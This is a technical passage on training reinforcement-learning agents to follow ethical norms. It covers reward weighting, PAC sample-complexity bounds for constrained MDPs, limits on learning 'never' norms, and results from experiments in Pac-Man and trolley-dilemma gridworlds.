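In 2024, Mayoral Macau and colleagues moved the game to a 16-by-32 grid. Their five agents, two of them efficient, saw only the 9-by-9 area around them, and each trained neural networks with its own copy of PPO. The researchers accept that this gives up the guarantee, since they know of no deep learning algorithm with the required convergence proof. They aim instead for an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount by deviating alone.

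To find a weight, they trained the agents once at a weight of 10, as an ethical reference, and once at 0. For each agent, they computed the weight at which its weighted scores in the two outcomes would be equal. For one efficient agent, donating lowered the task return by 39.3 and raised the ethical return by 15.6, so this weight was 39.3/15.6, or about 2.5. This was the largest value for any agent, so they added a small margin and retrained all the agents at 2.6. They stopped the search there because the results were close enough to the reference.

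These ratios compare a world where everyone behaves ethically with one where nobody does, so they do not measure what a single agent would gain by keeping its surplus while the others continue to donate. The retraining is a better test of that incentive, because each agent could have learned to stop donating.

At a weight of 0, the five agents never all survived. At a weight of 2.6, all five survived in each of 1,000 simulations, and none took a donation it did not need. With 95 per cent confidence, the trained agents would therefore take an unneeded donation in at most about 0.3 per cent of episodes in the same environment.

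## Learning from limited data and with neural networks

The apple-gathering agents committed no violations in 1,000 simulations, which puts an upper bound on their violation rate but does not show that the rate is zero. Training has a similar limit, because the convergence theorem for Q-learning does not bound how many tries an agent needs. The usual standard for finite data is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) applies this standard to MDPs by requiring that, for any $\varepsilon>0$ and any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the algorithm return a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of transitions it samples may grow only polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$, $|S|$ and $|A|$.

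### What a clean record proves

Suppose a new road leads to a violation with probability $p$ on each ride. The courier then sees no violation in $n$ rides with probability $(1-p)^n$. At $p=0.01$, she sees no violation in 100 rides with probability 0.37, and she needs 299 rides to bring this probability below 0.05. At $p=0.005$, she would still see no violation in 299 rides with probability 0.22.

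More data does not remove the problem, because $p$ can always be smaller. Suppose one of two roads is safe and the other leads to a violation with probability $p$, but the courier doesn't know which is which. If $p$ is one in a million, there is a 0.90 probability that she sees no violation in 100,000 rides on each road. She then has to guess, and whatever rule she uses, at least one of the roads is such that, if it is the risky one, she picks it with probability at least 0.45. No finite number of rides is enough for every $p$, so no algorithm can guarantee exact compliance from data alone.

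Approximate compliance is easier, because a wrong guess raises her expected penalty only in proportion to $p$. A $p$ too small to detect therefore has a negligible effect at accuracy $\varepsilon$. More generally, the weighted reward defines an ordinary MDP, which an agent can learn in the PAC sense. The resulting policy has an ethical shortfall of at most $\varepsilon/(w-w^*)$, by the earlier near-optimality bound.

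However, the threshold $w^*$ depends on the unknown transition probabilities. A designer who doesn't know $w^*$ can use the weaker bound $(B+\varepsilon)/w$ on the ethical shortfall, where $B$ limits how much task value any policy can gain over an ethical-optimal one. With task rewards between 0 and 10 and $\gamma=0.9$, $B$ is at most 100, so guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.01 requires a weight of about 10,000. If a violation has a penalty of 1, this weight makes the range of rewards about a thousand times wider. The standard bound on the number of samples grows with the square of that range, so the bound becomes about a million times larger.

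### Knowledge that restores exact compliance

A designer who knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are, can guarantee exact compliance without any data, because the test for violation-free policies needs nothing else. The agent then learns the task using only the actions that pass it.

A floor on the probabilities also helps. Suppose every possible transition has probability at least 0.01, and treat each violation as a transition to a marked state. A model with 20 states and 4 actions has 1,600 combinations of state, action and next state. If the agent tries each of the 80 state-action pairs 1,033 times, it sees every possible transition with probability at least 0.95, because $1600\times0.99^{1033}$ is just below 0.05. That takes about 83,000 tries in total. The agent can then run the test on the transitions it has seen. If the floor were 0.001, it would need about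 ten times as many tries. The guarantee depends on the floor being correct, which the designer has to justify from knowledge of the environment, not from the same data.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) cites earlier work that relies on other kinds of knowledge: a safe action in every state, a safe policy whose expected cost the designer knows, or safety functions that satisfy regularity conditions. A known safe policy is most useful when the norm allows some violation. Suppose the courier knows that the road is safe, knows nothing about the lane, and may commit 0.3 violations per ride on average. Even if the lane always led to a violation, she could try it on 30 per cent of her rides, and more often once she learned that it was safer. If the norm allows no violations, she can comply by staying on the road, but she can never test whether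 the lane is safe.

### How much data a budget needs

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, determined how many samples an agent needs to learn a constrained MDP. They assume a simulator that can sample the next state for any state and action. Both of their goals require a task value within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible within the budget. Under *relaxed feasibility*, the policy may exceed the budget by $\varepsilon$. Under *strict feasibility*, it may not exceed the budget at all. Up to logarithmic factors, the numbers of samples are

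$$\text{relaxed: }\;\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2},\qquad\qquad\text{strict: }\;\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}.$$

The *Slater constant* $\zeta=d-\min_\pi C^\pi$ is the gap between the cost limit $d$ and the lowest cost any policy can achieve. For a budget norm, this is the amount of violation the norm allows above the unavoidable minimum.

The algorithm is nearly the same in both cases:

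1. Sample every state-action pair equally often and estimate the transition probabilities.
2. Add a small random amount to each task reward, so that no two actions tie for best.
3. Run the primal-dual method on the estimated model, rounding the price of violations to a grid.
4. Return a mixture of the policies from all rounds.

The main difference is that, in the third step, the algorithm loosens the budget slightly for relaxed feasibility and tightens it for strict feasibility.

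The tightening explains why the strict bound is larger. If the algorithm lowers the budget by $\Delta$, an error below $\Delta$ in the estimated cost can't push the true cost over the original budget. But a lower budget also reduces the task value, by up to $\Delta$ times the Lagrange multiplier. By the earlier bound, this multiplier can be as high as about $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$ when task rewards lie between 0 and 1, so $\Delta$ must be about $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$ to keep the loss below $\varepsilon$. Estimating a value to accuracy $\Delta$ takes about $1/((1-\gamma)^3\Delta^2)$ samples per pair, and substituting for $\Delta$ gives the strict bound.

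At $\gamma=0.9$, the strict bound is $100/\zeta^2$ times the relaxed one. A norm that allows 0.5 violations above the minimum therefore needs about 400 times as much data, and one that allows 0.05 needs about 40,000 times as much. Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. They construct problems in which a tiny error in the estimated cost makes the best policy appear to break the limit.

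When a norm requires as few violations as possible, $\zeta$ is zero, so the strict bound is infinite and no policy satisfies the tightened budget. The agent can't reliably detect this. Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate $\zeta$ to within a factor of two, but the number of extra samples grows as $1/\zeta^2$. The relaxed bound still applies because it doesn't involve $\zeta$, and learning under it takes no more data than in an ordinary MDP. A designer with no prior knowledge can therefore get a policy that is nearly ethical-optimal, but can't be certain that it is ethical.

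Even strict feasibility limits only the expected total, and the guarantee can fail with probability up to $\delta$. The policy is also a mixture, so the agent picks one policy at random at the start and keeps to it, like the courier who decides once on New Year's Day.

### Later improvements

Work from 2025 and 2026 extends these results to more settings, but the dependence on slack remains. Liu and colleagues' agent learns without a simulator, from whole episodes of $H$ steps. It needs about $|S||A|H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for relaxed feasibility and $|S||A|H^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ for strict feasibility. The strict guarantee covers the policy the agent returns, not those it follows while learning. Their bound on violations during training counts amounts below the limit against amounts above it, so a cautious episode can offset a harmful one.

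With several norms, the slack is the largest margin by which a single policy can stay within every limit at once. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) and *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) both assume that the slack is positive. A single absolute prohibition makes it zero, however large the other budgets are. For long-run averages, the strict bound in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) again grows as $1/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$.

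### Norms about an unlimited future

Discounting limits the harm from an undetected risk, and without it even approximate compliance may be impossible to learn. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes infinite runs, and an agent with an LTL norm tries to maximise the probability that its run satisfies the formula. Yang and colleagues prove that a PAC algorithm exists for a formula exactly when the formula is *finitary*, meaning that the first steps of a run, up to some fixed number, always determine whether the run satisfies it. The result holds even if the agent has a simulator and may use memory.

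Two environments illustrate the difficulty of learning from limited data. In both, the agent starts in a state $g$ and has two actions. One leads to a good state $h$ with probability $p$, the other leads to a bad state $q$ with probability $p$, and otherwise the agent stays in $g$. The environments differ only in which action leads to which state. Always taking the action that can lead to $h$ satisfies the norm "never reach $q$" with probability 1, while always taking the other violates it with probability 1, because the agent eventually reaches $q$. If $p$ is one in a million, the agent has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of observing anything that distinguishes the environments in 1,000 tries. A smaller $p$ makes them harder to tell apart, but always taking the wrong action still violates the norm with probability 1.

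This changes if the norm has a deadline, such as "don't reach $q$ in the next 20 steps", because the wrong action then breaks it with probability at most $20p$. To get within 0.01 of the best policy, the agent only has to detect values of $p$ above 0.0005, which takes about 6,000 tries of each action for 95 per cent confidence.

"Never ride through the lane" and "eventually hand in the wallet" are therefore not learnable in this sense, but "stay out of the lane for the next 20 steps" is. The norm that the courier must hand in her cash before the shift ends is also learnable, as long as it covers a single shift with a known maximum length. Other violation specifications are learnable too when episodes have a fixed time limit.

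Yang and colleagues describe several ways to avoid the result. The designer can use only finite-horizon norms, make assumptions about the environment, or accept a confidence interval that may turn out to be uninformative. The designer can also change the objective, for example by discounting penalties, which makes "never" learnable only because violations far in the future count for almost nothing.

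*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for long-run average rewards. Such rewards can encode norms of the form "never", so no PAC algorithm exists for them in general. The bound in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* is consistent with this because it also contains constants that depend on how the environment behaves, not only on its size.

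### Pac-Man after 9,000 games

Neufeld's 2022 experiment shows how far a learner can be from the limit after a fixed amount of training. In the small game, Pac-Man gets 500 points for eating all 11 food pellets, loses 500 if the ghost catches him, and loses 1 per step. A power pellet in one corner lets him eat the ghost for another 200 points, but the norms forbid eating the ghost. A violation-free policy exists, because Pac-Man can't eat the ghost if he never takes the power pellet.

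After 9,000 training games, blocking forbidden actions still reduced the number of ghosts the penalty-trained agents ate in 1,000 test games from 142 to 1, and raised their average score from 434 to 448. The policy they had learned was therefore not yet ethical-optimal. The weighted and lexicographic agents had identical results, so the way of combining the objectives was not the cause. The agents kept their estimates in a table and the game is small, which suggests they needed more training or better exploration.

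The one remaining violation was an accident, in which Pac-Man ran into the ghost just as he ate the power pellet. One violation in 1,000 games is compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.5 per cent.

A table of action-values would have been too big for the larger maze, so the agents estimated the values from features. Neufeld trained them for 300 games under norms that forbade eating either ghost.

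| Training | Actions blocked during play | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | no | 90.8% | 1,546 | 0.823 | 0.846 |
| Score and penalty | no | 91.9% | 1,228 | 0.019 | 0.015 |
| Score only | yes | 91.1% | 1,216 | 0.002 | 0.041 |
| Score and penalty | yes | 90.4% | 1,204 | 0.000 | 0.021 |

Blocking actions did not eliminate violations here. Neufeld suggests this is probably because Pac-Man sometimes gets trapped between two edible ghosts and has to eat one. The module checks only the current step, whereas the test for violation-free policies would have excluded the moves that led into the trap. Neufeld concludes that training with the penalty works better than blocking alone, but the difference between 34 and 43 ghosts eaten in 1,000 games could be due to chance. The drop from the ordinary learner is much larger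 and is outside the range of chance.

The lexicographic agent failed differently. With a threshold of 0 on the ethical value, it stayed at its starting position, where it could not break a norm. Approximation probably contributed, because the task reward affects the choice of action only when ethical values tie, and approximate values rarely do.

### Where the convergence proof fails

The proof that Q-learning converges assumes a separate estimate for every state-action pair. Updating one estimate then doesn't change the others, and each converges to an average of its own targets. With features or a neural network, many states share the same parameters, so correcting the estimate for one state changes the estimates for others.

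An example with two junctions shows what can go wrong. The first junction leads to the second, the second ends the ride, and all rewards are zero, so both junctions have a true value of zero. The learner has a single parameter $\theta$ and estimates the first junction's value as $\theta$ and the second's as $2\theta$, so $\theta=0$ represents both values exactly. At $\gamma=0.9$, an update at the first junction moves $\theta$ towards $0.9\times2\theta=1.8\theta$, which multiplies $\theta$ by $1+0.8\alpha$. An update at the second junction moves $2\theta$ towards zero, which multiplies $\theta$ by $1-4\alpha$.

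If the learner makes ten updates at the first junction for each one at the second, every round multiplies $\theta$ by about $1+4\alpha$. The estimate then grows without limit from any nonzero start, even though the learner updates both junctions forever and the step sizes satisfy both conditions of the theorem. With a table, the second estimate would go to zero regardless of the first, and the first would then go to zero too.

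Sharing parameters can also make the right values impossible to represent. For example, the Pac-Man agent whose features did not distinguish the ghosts' colours could not learn to eat only the blue one, however long it trained. A large network reduces this problem but does not by itself prevent the first one. PPO doesn't rely on the Q-learning proof, but its small policy updates can end in a local optimum.

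Neural agents can still learn norms in practice, as they did in the later deep-learning experiments in Pac-Man and in the Craftax study. The near-optimality bound applies to them too, because it depends on the policy and not on the algorithm that produced it, but the designer rarely knows the best possible weighted value, which is needed to calculate $\varepsilon$. The designer can test a finished policy without a convergence proof. If 2,995 independent test episodes contain no violation, the designer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one episode in a thousand contains one, provided that the environment and the policy stay the same.

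### Neural agents in trolley dilemmas

Rosen and colleagues trained neural agents on ranked norms in MoralityGym. The agent moves around a grid, where it can pull levers and push characters. It gains 100 points for reaching its goal and loses 100 if a trolley hits it. The *utility* ranking puts avoiding harm to humans first, then animals, then robots. A second ranking, *dual process*, also forbids the agent to harm anyone personally and, for each kind of character, ranks this norm above limiting the number of victims. Two other rankings add a norm to protect the agent itself.

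The study compared random actions with four kinds of training. The first used PPO with the task reward only. The second used PPO with an adaptive weight on moral cost, and the third used constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which is designed to keep each policy update within a cost limit. The fourth used PPO with a fixed weight of 50 on the cost, which is linear scalarisation. Most training runs lasted a million steps, and each setting had three random seeds. In the table, a score of 1 means full adherence to the ranked norms.

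| Dilemma and ranking | Random | Task only | Adaptive price | CPO | Fixed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard switch, utility | 0.297 | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.890 | 0.935 |
| Switch7 (larger), utility | 0.051 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.470 | 0.786 |
| Push or switch, utility | 0.249 | 0.163 | 0.037 | 0.873 | 0.946 |
| Push or switch, dual process | 0.467 | 0.413 | 0.347 | 0.704 | 0.931 |
| Push, switch or self-sacrifice, dual process with self-protection | 0.955 | 0.192 | 0.625 | 0.849 | 0.996 |

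The fixed weight had the highest score in all 14 combinations of dilemma and ranking that the paper reports. The adaptive weight did worse than random actions in 13 of them. Rosen and colleagues conclude that existing methods for safe reinforcement learning often fail on such dilemmas.

The scores alone make the comparison look clearer than it is. Both constrained methods had a cost limit of 0, but in dilemmas where every choice harms someone, no policy can meet that limit, so the slack is negative and the guarantees for constrained MDPs don't apply. The two constrained methods also came from a different software library. Its listed settings include a Gaussian policy, which normally outputs continuous numbers, although the agent has six discrete actions. A million steps also amount to only about 61 batches of experience at the stated batch length, which leaves little time for a penalty weight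 to adjust.

An agent can also score highly while failing on a lower norm. In the push-or-switch dilemma, personal harm has weight 200 and deaths have weight 1, so letting five people die instead of three adds $0.4/201$ to the normalised cost. With a weight of 50 on this cost, the difference in reward is about 0.1 points. Flipping the switch delays the goal by at least one step, which loses about 1 point at $\gamma=0.99$. Letting all five die therefore earns a higher weighted reward unless the weight on the cost is above about 500. Yet an agent that never pushes anyone and lets all five die still scores 0.995.

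This fits Rosen and colleagues' finding that CPO and the fixed-weight agent did best on the highest norms, often by sacrificing performance on lower ones. It also helps explain why random actions can score 0.955, since a random agent may rarely push anyone.

The software estimates adherence to each norm from 100 episodes by default. A policy that pushes a bystander in one per cent of episodes would therefore get a perfect score on the norm against pushing with probability 0.37.
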